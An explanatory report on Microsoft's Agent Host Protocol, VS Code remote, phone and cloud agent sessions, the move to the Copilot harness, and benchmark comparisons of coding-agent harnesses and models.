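Microsoft's *Releases* (2026) dates version 0.2.0 of the specification, the first to go through a formal release process, to May 28. Microsoft's *What is the Agent Host Protocol?* described the protocol at this stage as "not yet stabilized". Version 0.3.0 followed eight days later. It renamed several types, moved the list of changesets to another part of the state, and replaced the field that identified which client had supplied a tool. These changes required developers to revise any client built in May.

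VS Code moved to the new design while the protocol was still changing. By version 1.133, released on August 12, it was running agent sessions in the Agent Host. Two weeks later, Lourens and colleagues introduced the Agent Host to a wider audience and said the specification was still under active development.

On October 28 Microsoft wrote that AHP "just went 1.0", a release that broke compatibility again. Navigara's *Connor Peet*, a page that tracks one VS Code engineer's contributions, lists a change that adapts the editor to "AHP 1.0.0 breaking changes". The breaking changes included the removal of session-level forking, which in the drafts let a client copy a session up to a chosen turn. Clients written for the summer drafts probably needed more changes to work with version 1.0.

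The design makes some allowance for version differences. Clients and hosts compare capabilities when they connect, so a newer client can avoid features that an older host lacks. This matters for an editor with weekly releases, especially when the host is on a remote machine that is updated less often.

Microsoft has since presented the protocol as part of Copilot as a whole. In August, it gave the editor, the Agents window and a browser as examples of where the protocol would work. In November, Peet and Lourens (2026) promised that it would also work across apps, phones and the cloud, in an article on GitHub's engineering blog titled *Building the Agent Host Protocol for sessions that continue across devices*.

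### Building a client

Microsoft supplies libraries for developers who want to follow the changelog's "Build your own client" item. The Rust, TypeScript, Kotlin, Go and Swift libraries handle the connection and include the reducers, and the Swift one comes with an example iPhone app. There is also a .NET library, one release of which is numbered 0.9.0. Microsoft numbers the libraries separately from the specification, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the .NET library lags behind the protocol.

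Suppose the shop's developer wants a screen on the office wall that shows which agents need attention. The command `code agent host` starts a standalone host, which by default accepts connections only from the same computer and requires a token, a secret string that works like a password. The developer's program connects with one of the libraries, fetches the list of sessions, and receives a short update whenever a session's title or status changes, without needing to subscribe to the conversations.

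In the May draft, a session's status is a single number made up of separate flags. A session with a turn in progress has the value 8. One that is waiting for a person has the value 24, which is 8 for the turn in progress plus 16 for the missing input. An additional 32 means someone has viewed the session since it last changed. The wall screen could ignore the 32 and show 8 in gray and 24 in red.

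To add an Approve button, the developer would subscribe to the session and send the same action that VS Code's own windows send, which the host would handle the same way. A client can also offer its own tools to the agent, but, as with VS Code's windows, these work only while the client stays connected. The libraries can connect one client to several hosts, so the screen could include a colleague's machine too.

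Such a client can do a great deal of damage if misused. The June draft lets clients type into a session's terminals, and its list of requests includes writing, moving and deleting files. Trying a status screen written by a stranger therefore carries about the same risk as giving that stranger access to the command line.

### Whether an open protocol reduces dependence on Microsoft

Microsoft has released AHP under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, copy and change it, including in commercial products. There is little sign so far that other companies have adopted it. In June, Microsoft's *Implementations* listed only one server, the one in VS Code. The clients it listed were Microsoft's five libraries, VS Code itself, and a command-line program called AHPX. Other products may have adopted AHP since version 1.0 came out just over a month ago, but no rival editor is known to have done so.

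The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) has spread much further than the Agent Host's protocol, though it had a head start of most of a year. ACP's *Editors and IDEs* lists clients for JetBrains' programming tools, the text editors Emacs and Neovim, and the Chrome browser. Zed reports that JetBrains is helping to shape ACP as well as using it, so more than one company has a say in its future.

AHP remains in Microsoft's own code repository, while some other agent protocols have moved to a neutral foundation. Agent2Agent, which Google created so that agents could work with each other, joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, already belonged to the foundation. Outsiders can copy AHP's specification and develop it differently, but Microsoft decides which version VS Code supports.

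LSP is the best reason to expect this to matter less over time. It began in VS Code too, and duncan.dev's *The Agent Client Protocol* describes it as "a core feature of all the major editors" today, so a Microsoft protocol clearly can become a shared standard. But rival editors had much to gain from LSP, since one client gave them access to language servers that other people had written. With AHP, a rival would gain access to sessions on VS Code's host, or would have to build its own host. Editors that already reach many agents through ACP have less reason to do either.

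A company that uses Copilot in VS Code depends on Microsoft and GitHub for the interface its developers use, the host, the harness, and usually the subscription that pays for the models. AHP lets anyone willing to write a client replace the interface now, and it makes the host replaceable in principle. It doesn't make the harness or the subscription easier to replace, so GitHub still bills for a Copilot session run from a homemade client. VS Code also offers Claude and Codex, which makes the harness easier to replace, but that choice comes from Microsoft's adapters and doesn't depend on the protocol being public.

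For now, the protocol reduces dependence on VS Code's interface more than on Microsoft. A host from another company that worked with the Agents window would be much stronger evidence of independence from Microsoft than another client library would.

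## Continuing a session on another machine, in the cloud or from a phone

A session on an Agent Host can continue after its window closes, but the computer running the host must stay on. That computer can be the developer's laptop, another machine on the network, or a GitHub server.

VS Code's *Run and manage remote agent sessions* calls the computer that runs the agent the host machine and the device that displays the session the client machine. The project, tools and session stay on the host machine. Connecting copies nothing to the client, so a developer can use a phone to direct work on a program that the phone couldn't run.

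### The four arrangements

A developer can reach a remote machine through SSH or a dev tunnel. SSH is the standard way to log in to another computer over a network. A dev tunnel goes through a Microsoft relay service, which helps when a firewall blocks incoming connections. For phone control, the developer registers a computer with a GitHub account as a "GitHub environment", a confusing name because the computer is still the developer's own.

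| Where the agent runs | Code and tools | How to start | Clients that can join | What must stay running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own machine | On that machine | Start a session in either VS Code window | Both VS Code windows on the machine | VS Code, with the machine awake |
| Remote machine | On the remote machine | Choose SSH or Dev Tunnels in the Agents window, then a folder | The Agents window; over a tunnel, also its browser version | The remote machine, its Agent Host and any tunnel |
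| Developer's own machine, steered from GitHub Mobile | On the developer's machine | Share the machine as a GitHub environment, then open or start a session on the phone | GitHub Mobile, github.com, the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code | The machine, awake and online, with VS Code or a standalone host running |
| GitHub's cloud | In a separate workspace on GitHub's servers | Choose Cloud for a new session | The same five clients | Nothing of the developer's |

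When a developer controls a session from a phone, the session keeps running on the same machine. The phone can also reach a server, because since November developers have been able to share a machine they reach over SSH or a tunnel as a GitHub environment, according to *Visual Studio Code 1.147*. Microsoft cautions that the supported sessions and actions differ between clients.

In VS Code, a developer can move a session between the Agents window and the editor over a tunnel. With SSH, according to Microsoft, switching windows opens the right folder but doesn't continue the conversation.

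### One working day

The online shop's developer starts four sessions in the morning. One tidies the code for discounts on the laptop. Another runs the stock program's slow tests on an office server over SSH. A third translates the confirmation email, also on the laptop, and the developer follows it from a phone. The last runs in GitHub's cloud and updates the shop's help pages. All four use the Copilot harness.

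| What happens to the laptop | Laptop session | Office server session | Phone-steered session | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, the developer closes the project folder | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| 12:30, the lid closes and the laptop sleeps | Pauses | Continues | Pauses, out of the phone's reach | Continues |
| 17:00, the developer quits VS Code | Stops | Continues | Stops, unless a standalone host runs it | Continues |
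| 23:00, an update forces a restart | Stops | Continues | Stops | Continues |

The two laptop sessions survive the closed folder because they run on the Agent Host, though without any tools that the closed window supplied.

Sleep pauses programs without ending them, so both laptop agents can probably carry on when the lid opens, although a model's reply that was still arriving at 12:30 may be lost. The phone can't help during lunch, because it can't wake the laptop and connecting to an offline machine doesn't start its host.

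Whether a developer can keep steering a session from a phone after closing VS Code depends on how they started its host. If they shared the laptop from VS Code's menu, the host stops when VS Code closes, but a standalone host started from a terminal can keep running. Restarting the laptop stops both kinds of host.

The events in the table all happen to the laptop, so they don't affect the office server. If the server restarts for its own updates at 3:00, the agent running the stock tests stops.

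#### What is left after a restart

The 23:00 restart is roughly what happened to Suttie, who lost a conversation and a plan but kept the files. GitHub backs up session data to the developer's account by default and lets the developer search it later, according to its *Managing agent sessions*, so a developer might expect to keep the conversation and plan too.

VS Code's *Understand sessions and chats*, however, distinguishes saved history from live execution. A developer may be able to read an old conversation even after its agent has stopped and its workspace is gone. Suttie did not get even the conversation back and doesn't mention which harness was running, so it is hard to tell whether an Agent Host session would have preserved more.

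In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot CLI could restore sessions that had not exited cleanly, including those interrupted in the middle of a turn. Microsoft makes no equally specific promise in its guides to the Agent Host, so for a long task on a laptop it is sensible to have the agent write its plan and the checks it has finished to a file in the project.

### Sessions in GitHub's cloud

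A cloud session runs in a cloud sandbox, an isolated Linux environment that GitHub builds on Microsoft's Azure cloud. When a session stops, GitHub saves a snapshot of its files, environment variables and unfinished work, and restores them when the developer resumes it. Deleting the session also deletes the snapshot.

GitHub's guide gives an example much like the changelog's, except that the developer finishes by resuming the session in Copilot CLI. If the developer sends a correction, the agent acts on it after its current tool call ends. Each correction uses AI credits from the developer's Copilot plan.

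The developer has to choose the cloud before starting a session. According to Microsoft's guides, a session on a laptop can't move there, although the changelog's mention of picking up "the same session" could suggest that it can. A new cloud session gets neither the local conversation nor uncommitted changes. Someone who has to leave in the middle of a task can commit the unfinished work, push it to GitHub, and start a new cloud session with a written summary of what remains.

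GitHub charges for a sandbox's running time, memory and stored snapshots. At the prices GitHub listed in June, a sandbox with 8 GiB of memory would cost about 17 cents an hour, or about $11 if it ran from Friday evening to Monday morning, not counting the model. GitHub says that charges continue until the session stops or someone deletes it, and that it bills for the memory a session reserves, whether or not the agent uses it. Closing the client or marking the task as done doesn't shut the sandbox down.

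Colleagues may be able to see a cloud session. By default, GitHub shows Copilot cloud agent sessions to everyone with access to the repository, while sessions from VS Code and other local clients stay private until the developer shares them. VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* explains that new cloud sessions in the Agents window use cloud sandboxes instead of the cloud agent's older system. The safest assumption is that these sessions are also visible to everyone with access to the repository.

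Microsoft and GitHub still label cloud sessions differently. In early December, VS Code's security guide called them experimental, and Microsoft announced no change in the highlights of VS Code 1.149 on December 2. GitHub's guide to managing sessions does not call them experimental. Perhaps GitHub considers its servers ready while Microsoft considers the editor's connection to them unfinished. A team that depends on cloud sessions should make sure it can also reach them through github.com or Copilot CLI.

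GitHub has also made cloud sandboxes easier to access. In June, a company's administrators had to enable a separate policy before developers could use them. GitHub's *Managing cloud sandboxes for your organization or enterprise* now describes a broader policy, "Copilot in the cloud", which is on by default. Administrators can no longer turn off only the sandboxes, though they can set a budget for them.

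### Starting from Slack or Teams

Since August, people have been able to start an agent session by mentioning @GitHub in Slack or Microsoft Teams. The team can follow the session and direct it together. According to the Universe changelog, developers can also start a session in a direct message and continue it in VS Code and the other Copilot clients.

This is useful when a problem first comes up in conversation. For example, if a colleague reports that the shop's discount page is broken, the developer can ask @GitHub to investigate and later open the same session in VS Code to read the proposed fix.

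Suttie had not tried this route and was "slightly wary" of how it would work in practice. Caution is reasonable because a chat message is often vaguer than a request typed beside the code, and the cloud agent can't see changes that exist only on someone's laptop. If several people can direct the agent, a team should also find out whose repository access it uses before trying this in a busy channel.

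### Control from a phone

Phone control was about six months old when GitHub presented it at Universe. GitHub's *Remote control CLI sessions on web and mobile in public preview* (2026) introduced the first version in April. A developer ran `copilot --remote`, and the terminal showed a link and a QR code that opened the session on another device. Only the person who started the session could see it. In May, GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) extended the feature to VS Code and projects stored outside GitHub.

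In the older version, the developer had to start a session at the computer first. A GitHub environment makes the whole machine available, so the developer can also start new tasks from the phone.

Suttie could not find the `--github-environment` flag outside the changelog, and it is still hard to confirm. In late November, Microsoft's Agent Host page listed only `--tunnel` for the `code agent host` command. The flag may well work, since its name matches the feature's, but developers no longer need it because Microsoft documents a menu instead. Clicking the antenna icon in the Agents window or the Chat view opens Remote Connections, where the developer selects GitHub Environments. Microsoft still labels this feature a preview.

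### Previews, scheduled requests and delegated work

Opening a website from a remote session used to be awkward. An agent on the office server can start the shop's website at an address such as `localhost:3000`, but "localhost" always refers to the computer on which the address is opened, so entering it in the laptop's browser connects to the laptop instead of the server.

Version 1.145 added a preview feature that loads such pages through the remote host, so the developer can click through the shop in the Agents window. Its setting is `workbench.browser.enableRemoteProxy`. The same connection carries canvases, interactive displays that the agent and developer share. In version 1.147, Microsoft extended it to HTML files that an agent has written on the remote machine.

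Version 1.147 also introduced Send Later, an experimental way to schedule a single request. The developer picks a time from the send button's menu, or asks the agent to "check the build in 10 minutes". If the agent is busy then, the request is queued.

Send Later works only for sessions on the developer's own computer. If the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, VS Code doesn't wake it, and sends the missed request once the host is running again. That delay is fine for "summarize last night's test results" but risky for anything that has to happen before a deadline, for which a cloud automation is a better choice.

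Another experimental feature lets an agent pass work to another of the developer's machines. For example, an agent on the laptop can ask one on a connected Windows computer to run the shop's tests and report back. The code must already be on that computer, because VS Code doesn't copy it there. The Agents window on the laptop has to stay open so that the two agents can exchange messages. The developer also has to ask for the second agent's answer in the request, because it doesn't return automatically.

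### What remote access exposes

According to Microsoft, a client that connects through a GitHub environment gets "trusted-owner access" to the machine's sessions, tools and workspace, whereas the April version exposed one terminal session. Someone who takes over a developer's GitHub account, or picks up their unlocked phone, could now direct agents on the developer's computer. Those agents can use whatever the computer can reach, including the test database in the shop's case. Microsoft's first advice is therefore to protect the GitHub account and connect only from trusted devices.

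GitHub also keeps a copy of these sessions, and the conversations are not end-to-end encrypted, so GitHub could read them. This matters most to companies that keep their code off GitHub, since a conversation with an agent can contain a lot of that code.

Users must sign in to dev tunnels by default. If a developer allows anonymous access, anyone who discovers the address can start an agent on the machine. If that agent doesn't need approval for its tool calls, it can run commands with the developer's credentials.

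SSH has a less obvious weakness, because while a developer is connected, VS Code can let commands on the server use the laptop's Git credentials to fetch and push code. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) points out that an agent left running on the server can use them too. The agent loses access when the developer disconnects and regains it at the next connection, even if the developer has reconnected for an unrelated job. Other tools that forward credentials, including some for cloud services and Docker, create the same risk.

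That warning dates from February, before Microsoft released remote sessions in the Agents window, and it describes a possible theft rather than an actual one. But it is more relevant now that Microsoft encourages developers to leave agents running on servers after they disconnect. The best protection is to give the server its own credentials, limited to the repositories the agent needs. Microsoft also recommends using credentials with only the necessary permissions.

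Developers can also limit which files and network addresses an agent's commands can access. Microsoft's sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default, so developers worried about stolen code have to restrict them. Typing `/sandbox policy` in a Copilot session shows the restrictions in force. These settings don't carry over to cloud sessions, which have their own controls.

Disconnecting a phone or laptop doesn't stop the sharing or the agent. The developer ends sharing by selecting Off under Remote Connections on the host machine, and stops the agent by stopping the task in its session. A developer who suspects an intruder needs to do both, then replace any credentials the agent could have used.

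## The Copilot harness becomes the default

A session's harness affects how the agent works, wherever the session runs. Until October 2026, new sessions in VS Code normally used a harness that Microsoft wrote for the editor, labeled Local in the menu. Version 1.143, released on October 21, made the Copilot harness the default. GitHub's terminal program and desktop app run on the same software, so agents should now behave more alike across VS Code and those two apps. Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness in February 2027, and some developers who rely on it have objected.

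### What the harness does in each round

Fixing the shop's discount function took one turn, and the model replied five times. Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, calls each pass through the loop a round, so that turn had five rounds. Kasper was describing VS Code's own harness as it stood in May, apparently the one now called Local, but Microsoft describes the same basic cycle for harnesses in general. In each round, the harness sends the model a prompt and runs any tools the model calls. The prompt includes the instructions, the conversation and a description of the project's structure. Each tool has a schema that lists the inputs it accepts, and the harness checks the model's inputs before running the tool.

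Finally, the harness determines whether to start another round. A reply without tool calls normally ends the turn. The harness also stops if the developer cancels or the agent reaches a limit on tool calls.

Developers can change the last step for a project with a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent is about to finish and can make it continue. The online shop's developer could use one to keep an agent working until every test passes.

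The harness rebuilds the prompt in every round, so it resends much of the same text to the model. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. If the instructions, tools and request take up *p* tokens and each round adds *r* more, the total input over *n* rounds is *np* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2. With 10,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per round, five rounds use 70,000 input tokens and fifty rounds use 2.95 million, about 42 times as many.

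A harness can reduce this cost by keeping the start of the prompt unchanged, because providers often charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. It can also replace earlier rounds with a summary, and has to do so when the conversation approaches the limit of what the model can process at once. But a summary can leave out something important. If it omits the developer's request to round half cents up, the model no longer has that instruction unless it appears elsewhere in the prompt.

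### Why the same model does better in one harness than another

Models from different companies work best with different tools. Kasper gives file editing as an example. Claude models use a tool that replaces one piece of text with another, while GPT models use one that applies a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add.

Google's Gemini models needed reminders to call tools instead of describing what they were about to do. If a model replies "I'll run the tests now" without a tool call, the harness may treat the reply as final and end the loop without running the tests. Gemini also had trouble when the history contained a tool call with no result. Microsoft wrote different instructions even for two versions of the same Claude model.

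The amount of reasoning a harness requests can also affect token use and results. Microsoft tests VS Code's agents on its own benchmark, VSC-Bench, which covers work in the editor, terminal and browser. In 40 runs across eight combinations of model and reasoning level, agents at the highest level used more tokens than those at the level below but solved slightly fewer tasks. Before merging harness changes that could affect agents' behavior, the team benchmarks them.

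Microsoft has published larger effects from replacing a whole harness. In November it moved Visual Studio, a separate and older programming product, to the software behind the Copilot harness. Abo Sheasha (2026), in *Copilot in Visual Studio Just Got a Major Upgrade*, reports a test of the old and new versions on 157 tasks from real C# projects, using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A task counted as solved only if the previously failing tests passed and no other tests broke. The old version solved 103 tasks (66 percent) and the new one solved 124 (79 percent).

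A gap of 21 tasks is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck alone. Microsoft chose to show the largest gain, but the new version did better with every model tested.

In another test, Microsoft (2026) compared the Copilot harness with the standard one in Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents. The Copilot harness raised the share of tasks passed by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and 22.1 points with an Anthropic model. Switching models made little difference.

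Persistence may explain much of the gain. After a failed tool call, agents in the Copilot harness kept trying to solve the problem in 84 to 91 percent of cases, compared with less than 7 percent in the standard harness. For example, an agent might install a missing package and rerun the tests instead of reporting the error and stopping. The Copilot harness made nearly twice as many model calls, but better caching still cut the net cost of processing input by 15 to 21 percent.

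Both tests support the claim that a harness can matter a lot. They are weaker evidence about the change in VS Code because neither used the Local harness as its baseline.

### GitHub's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

Developers choosing between current coding agents need a comparison of Copilot CLI with the model makers' own tools, which GitHub reports in *Evaluating performance and efficiency of the GitHub Copilot agentic harness*. GitHub ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in both Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The table shows whether Copilot solved more or fewer tasks than the model maker's tool.

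| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 bugs from public Python projects | More | More | Fewer | Fewer |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make harder changes that take several steps | Slightly fewer | More | More | More |
| SkillsBench | Use skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work | Fewer | Fewer | More | More |
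| Win-Hill | Complete tasks inside Windows containers | Same or more | Same or more | Same or more | Same or more |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Complete 89 tasks in a terminal | More | More | Fewer | Same |

Copilot solved fewer tasks in six of the twenty pairings. GitHub attributes the differences in both directions to normal variation between runs and calls the result "effective parity", which is consistent with the mixed results.

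Copilot had a clearer advantage in token use, with fewer tokens in 18 of the 20 pairings. The exceptions were the two GPT models on SWE-bench Verified, where it used 7 and 4 percent more.

To isolate the harness, GitHub gave each pair the same model, context limit and medium reasoning level, and turned off web access and MCP servers. Each agent received one request and had up to two hours to complete it. However, developers often use these tools with web access and MCP servers on, and they correct the agent as it works. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a harness handles corrections.

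For benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks, GitHub ran each agent five times and reported the best run. This is a weakness because it favors agents whose scores vary more between runs. Suppose two harnesses both solve 60 percent of tasks on average, but one has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and the other 4. Their best scores out of five would average about 62.3 and 64.7 percent.

A separate analysis of TerminalBench used each tool's default settings and showed the spread across all runs. GitHub says that in this analysis Copilot always completed at least as many tasks as its competitor with the same model, although it trailed with GPT-5.4 in the main comparison. The differences in settings and scoring method may have been enough to change the ranking.

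GitHub makes one of the products compared, and it also chose the benchmarks and settings. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks, but Win-Hill, where Copilot never trailed, is internal to GitHub. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since the tests. The results are reasonable evidence that Copilot CLI could match its main rivals on these tasks. They also suggest that a difference of a few points is a poor reason to choose one harness over another.

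They also don't contradict Microsoft's tests. The large gains in those tests came from replacing older or more general harnesses, while GitHub compared three products that their makers had already tuned for coding. Once a harness handles a model's tools and errors well, switching to another good one may improve little except cost.

### One harness for several products

Earlier in the year, VS Code offered both Local sessions and Copilot CLI sessions, so when GitHub introduced permission levels for agents in the spring, it had to specify that they applied to both. The menu now has a single Copilot choice, which uses the same runtime as Copilot CLI and works inside the Agent Host.

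Other editors have made the same change. Dong (2026) announced in June that Copilot in JetBrains' programming tools would use Copilot CLI as its default harness and convert existing local sessions automatically. Visual Studio followed in November.

This saves GitHub and Microsoft from building the same feature several times. Users get improvements sooner and have fewer differences to learn. According to Microsoft's notes for version 1.144, as reprinted by Releasebot, developers will be able to write customizations once and use them consistently across Copilot products. But VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* warns that a shared runtime does not guarantee identical tools, models, permissions or customizations, and that personal settings may not carry over, so a team should test its customizations in each product it uses.

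Microsoft renamed the GitHub Copilot harness the Microsoft Copilot harness on the day of Universe. Collier (2026) notes in *Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry* that the underlying software kit was previously called the GitHub Copilot SDK. Abo Sheasha calls it the Microsoft Copilot SDK but says GitHub develops it. The label in VS Code's menu is still just "Copilot". Microsoft told Copilot Studio customers that the name change would not affect their existing agents' capabilities or billing.

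#### Copilot CLI in the installation

GitHub had included Copilot CLI in VS Code since version 1.110 in March. At Universe, it announced that developers can now install the `copilot` command itself on their computers while setting up the editor.

Developers who want to start a session in a terminal and continue it in the editor no longer need a separate download. They still need a Copilot plan or another supported way to pay for model use.

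### What users missed in the new harness

The Local harness let developers accept or reject each of an agent's edits while reading the code. Version 1.143 brought only the "Keep" button to the Copilot harness, and "Undo" followed a week later. VS Code's 1.145 notes describe both as features of the previous release, "as you could do with the Local harness". Version 1.145 fixed the tracking of simultaneous edits to one file and made files on remote machines open on the right computer.

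Some users also waited a long time for replies, partly because of MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools. A harness has to give the model a list of tools before the model can use them, so a server that never finishes loading its list can hold up the whole request. VS Code reduced these delays in version 1.143 after users reported them. Two weeks later, Microsoft made long conversations open and scroll more smoothly, though that doesn't make the agent faster.

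These fixes did not satisfy everyone. KIberblick's *VS Code schaltet Local Harness im Februar ab* (2026), a report by a German site about AI, describes a public request to keep the Local harness as an optional add-on. In the request, users said that the Copilot harness was slower and that they still missed file-by-file review of changes and support for workspaces with several repositories. The VS Code team replied that it was using the feedback to improve the Copilot harness, but did not address the request to keep the Local harness.

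File review had officially returned by then. The objectors may have tried an earlier version or found the replacement less useful. The feature was still labeled experimental in early November, so they had some reason to doubt that it was finished.

Add-ons are a harder problem because, according to VS Code's guide, Copilot sessions can't use every built-in or add-on tool that worked in Local sessions. If the shop's agent relied on one of the missing tools to read the stock database, the session might open normally but be unable to do its job. Microsoft asks developers to report missing tools but has not promised that all of them will work by February.

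#### Developers with their own models

The Local harness can use any model that a developer has configured in VS Code, including one that runs on the developer's own computer. In the Copilot harness, local models and the use of one's own key for a model provider are still experimental. GitHub presents support for both as a strength of its harness. That may be true of the shared software, but VS Code's connection to it isn't finished.

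KIberblick argues that this mainly hurts teams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland that avoid cloud models or GitHub accounts for privacy reasons. Developers with an Anthropic key can instead use the Claude harness in VS Code, which accepts the key directly. Teams that run a model on their own server have fewer options. KIberblick suggests they use Cline, an add-on that has its own agent and supports local models without Copilot, or switch to another editor such as Zed.

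### Moving before February 2027

Microsoft announced the removal of the Local harness on November 11, with version 1.146. The harness will keep working for about three months but will get no new features, and Microsoft has given no exact removal date. A week earlier, version 1.145 had already removed the Local tools for installing add-ons, running VS Code commands and creating new workspaces.

The VS Code release notes give three main reasons for the move: the shared software, sessions that continue in the background, and company rules that the Local harness doesn't enforce. Brigit Murtaugh also defended the move in a November 18 post, "The Copilot harness: Building on a shared foundation", which Microsoft's *VS Code Blog* introduces as "guided by data and user feedback".

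There is a strong case for a single harness, because maintaining two means building many features twice, and an agent that stops when its window closes is clearly worse for long tasks. The case for removing Local in February is weaker, because Microsoft is asking some developers to exchange a stable way of using their own models for an experimental one. Waiting until the new way is no longer labeled experimental would address one of users' main objections without keeping Local forever.

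To move an existing conversation, a developer opens the Local session and selects Copilot, Claude or Codex in the menu. VS Code carries the history over, but the new harness may have different tools and permissions.

Customizations need more care. According to KIberblick, VS Code has a migration tool for them, with several gaps:

- Prompt files, which store requests for reuse, become skills. They lose their settings for the agent, model and tools.
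- Custom agents, which combine instructions with a choice of tools, move to new folders. Some tool names change, so `runSubagent` becomes `task`.
- Saved groups of tools no longer work, and developers have to list the tools in each custom agent instead.
- Hooks, the scripts that run at set points in an agent's work, need converting by hand.
- MCP servers lose any passwords saved in the editor and any questions they asked at startup.

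Suppose the shop has a prompt file that checks a release using a cheap model and tools that can only read files. Migration keeps the instructions but drops the model and tool limits, so the agent may run on a more expensive model and may be able to edit the code it was supposed to check. The developer can restore the tool limit by putting the instructions in a custom agent.

Microsoft recommends testing the migration on a pilot project with backups, because the original and migrated customizations do not stay in sync. A good test would include a real task that uses the team's add-ons and MCP servers, since a simple coding request might not need the parts missing after migration.

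Companies can postpone the change with a setting that keeps Local as the default, but Microsoft will remove that setting in February too. According to a VS Code warning, the setting stops the automatic switch to Copilot even when a company requires a sandbox or particular permissions, and the Local harness does not enforce some of those security rules.

### Choosing Claude or Codex instead

The Claude and Codex harnesses each bring their maker's own agent software into the editor:

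| | Copilot | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Copilot SDK | Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI's Codex, through OpenAI's add-on or an experimental Agent Host connection |
| In the menu by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model access | A Copilot plan; own keys are experimental | A Copilot plan or a Claude key | Copilot Pro+ or a ChatGPT account |
| GitHub's cloud sessions | Yes | No | No |
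| If a company centrally manages Copilot's settings | Available | Disabled | Disabled |

The ChatGPT option in the table applies to the Agent Host connection, which works even with a free account. OpenAI's add-on has its own sign-in rules.

The Claude harness suits a developer who already uses Claude Code, because it reads the same project configuration and keeps Anthropic's commands and permission modes. MCP servers set up in VS Code also work in Claude sessions, as GitHub announced in the spring. A developer with both a Copilot plan and a Claude key can switch between the two during a session, and the model they choose determines which account is billed for the next turn.

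Codex likewise keeps OpenAI's own approval settings. It takes more work to set up because the developer has to choose whether to get its models through Copilot or ChatGPT. VS Code saves this choice for each session.

Both harnesses can also run without a GitHub account, though this is experimental and works only in the Agents window. Users who pay the model maker directly are subject to that company's usage limits and data terms.

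In return, the developer gives up parts of Copilot. Canvases work only in Copilot sessions, and hooks written for one harness may not work in another. The choice is also difficult to reverse, because the developer can't move a conversation from a Claude or Codex session to a different harness. They can open a second chat beside it with another harness, but that starts a new conversation.

GitHub's benchmark results give little reason to expect a Claude model to solve more tasks in Claude's harness than in Copilot's. Familiar commands, existing configuration and the way a developer pays are better reasons to choose one harness over the other. Many employees won't have that choice, because once Microsoft removes Local, developers at companies that centrally manage Copilot's sandbox or permissions will have Copilot as the only harness built into VS Code.

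## Choosing and combining models: Compare Models and Copilot Fusion

Copilot offers about 30 models from six companies. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists prices from 10 cents to $10 per million input tokens. Using an expensive model to rename a variable wastes money, but a cheap one may fail at a change that affects ten files and leave the developer to start again.

Developers often can't choose between models from their descriptions alone. For example, GitHub's comparison guide recommends both Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 for "complex problem-solving challenges" and "sophisticated reasoning". Releases around Universe also let developers try several models on the same task and compare the results, or have Copilot Fusion choose and combine models for them.

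### The model picker, own keys and Auto

Developers choose a model from the model picker menu and can switch at any time. VS Code's *Use the agent harness and models you want* suggests comparing models' speed, reasoning and context limits instead of using one model for every job. Some models also have a thinking-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Higher effort can help with a bug that takes several steps to trace, but on a small edit it may only add time and cost. According to VS Code's *Understand language models*, the default levels suit most work.

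Since the May releases, developers have also been able to use models connected with their own provider key on isolated networks without a GitHub sign-in, according to GitHub. Features such as inline code suggestions still need Copilot's own models. Version 1.143 added an experimental option to run a small Microsoft model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, on the developer's computer. Other tools in the session can still use the network, so a local model doesn't guarantee that code stays on the machine.

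Developers who don't want to choose a model can select Auto, which picks one for each request based on the difficulty of the task and the models available. In the Insiders edition, developers can also write their own rules with a model router, for example to send changes to several files to a reasoning model and small edits to a faster one.

### Comparing models on the same task

Compare Models, still in preview, runs in the Agents window:

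1. The developer writes a prompt and selects several models or harnesses.
2. VS Code gives each of them the same prompt. They work in parallel, and each agent's code changes stay separate.
3. The results appear side by side.
4. If the developer wants a recommendation, another model acts as the judge and picks one of the results.
5. The developer can also use Synthesize to combine ideas from several results in one solution.

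Suppose the online shop's developer wants to stop customers from using two discount codes on one order. The first model adds a check to the checkout page. The second adds the check on the server, and the third does the same with a clearer error message. A customer could bypass the first check by sending an order straight to the server, so a good judge would reject that solution. Synthesize could then add the third model's message to the second model's code.

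Keeping each agent's changes separate can also cause problems. According to VS Code's guide to the Agents window, a new worktree starts from committed files. It leaves out uncommitted edits and, by default, files that Git ignores, such as installed packages and local settings. If a comparison uses worktrees with default settings, all the agents may miss a function the developer wrote that morning, or fail to run the tests because a package is missing. It is best to commit the relevant work first and include the setup steps in the prompt.

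A single comparison is also weak evidence of which model is better in general, since the same model can give different results for the same prompt. Suppose one model solves 70 percent of a team's tasks and another solves 60 percent, and their failures are independent. In 100 comparisons, exactly one model would succeed about 46 times, and about 18 of those times it would be the weaker one. A developer who chose a default model after one trial could easily choose the wrong one. Comparing harnesses makes the result harder to interpret, because the tools and instructions change along with the model.

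#### How much a judge can add

A judge is useful only if it can tell good solutions from bad ones. If three models each have a 60 percent chance of solving a task, again with independent failures, at least one of them would succeed about 94 percent of the time. A judge that picked at random would leave the success rate at 60 percent, while a perfect judge would raise it to about 94 percent, failing only when all three solutions were wrong.

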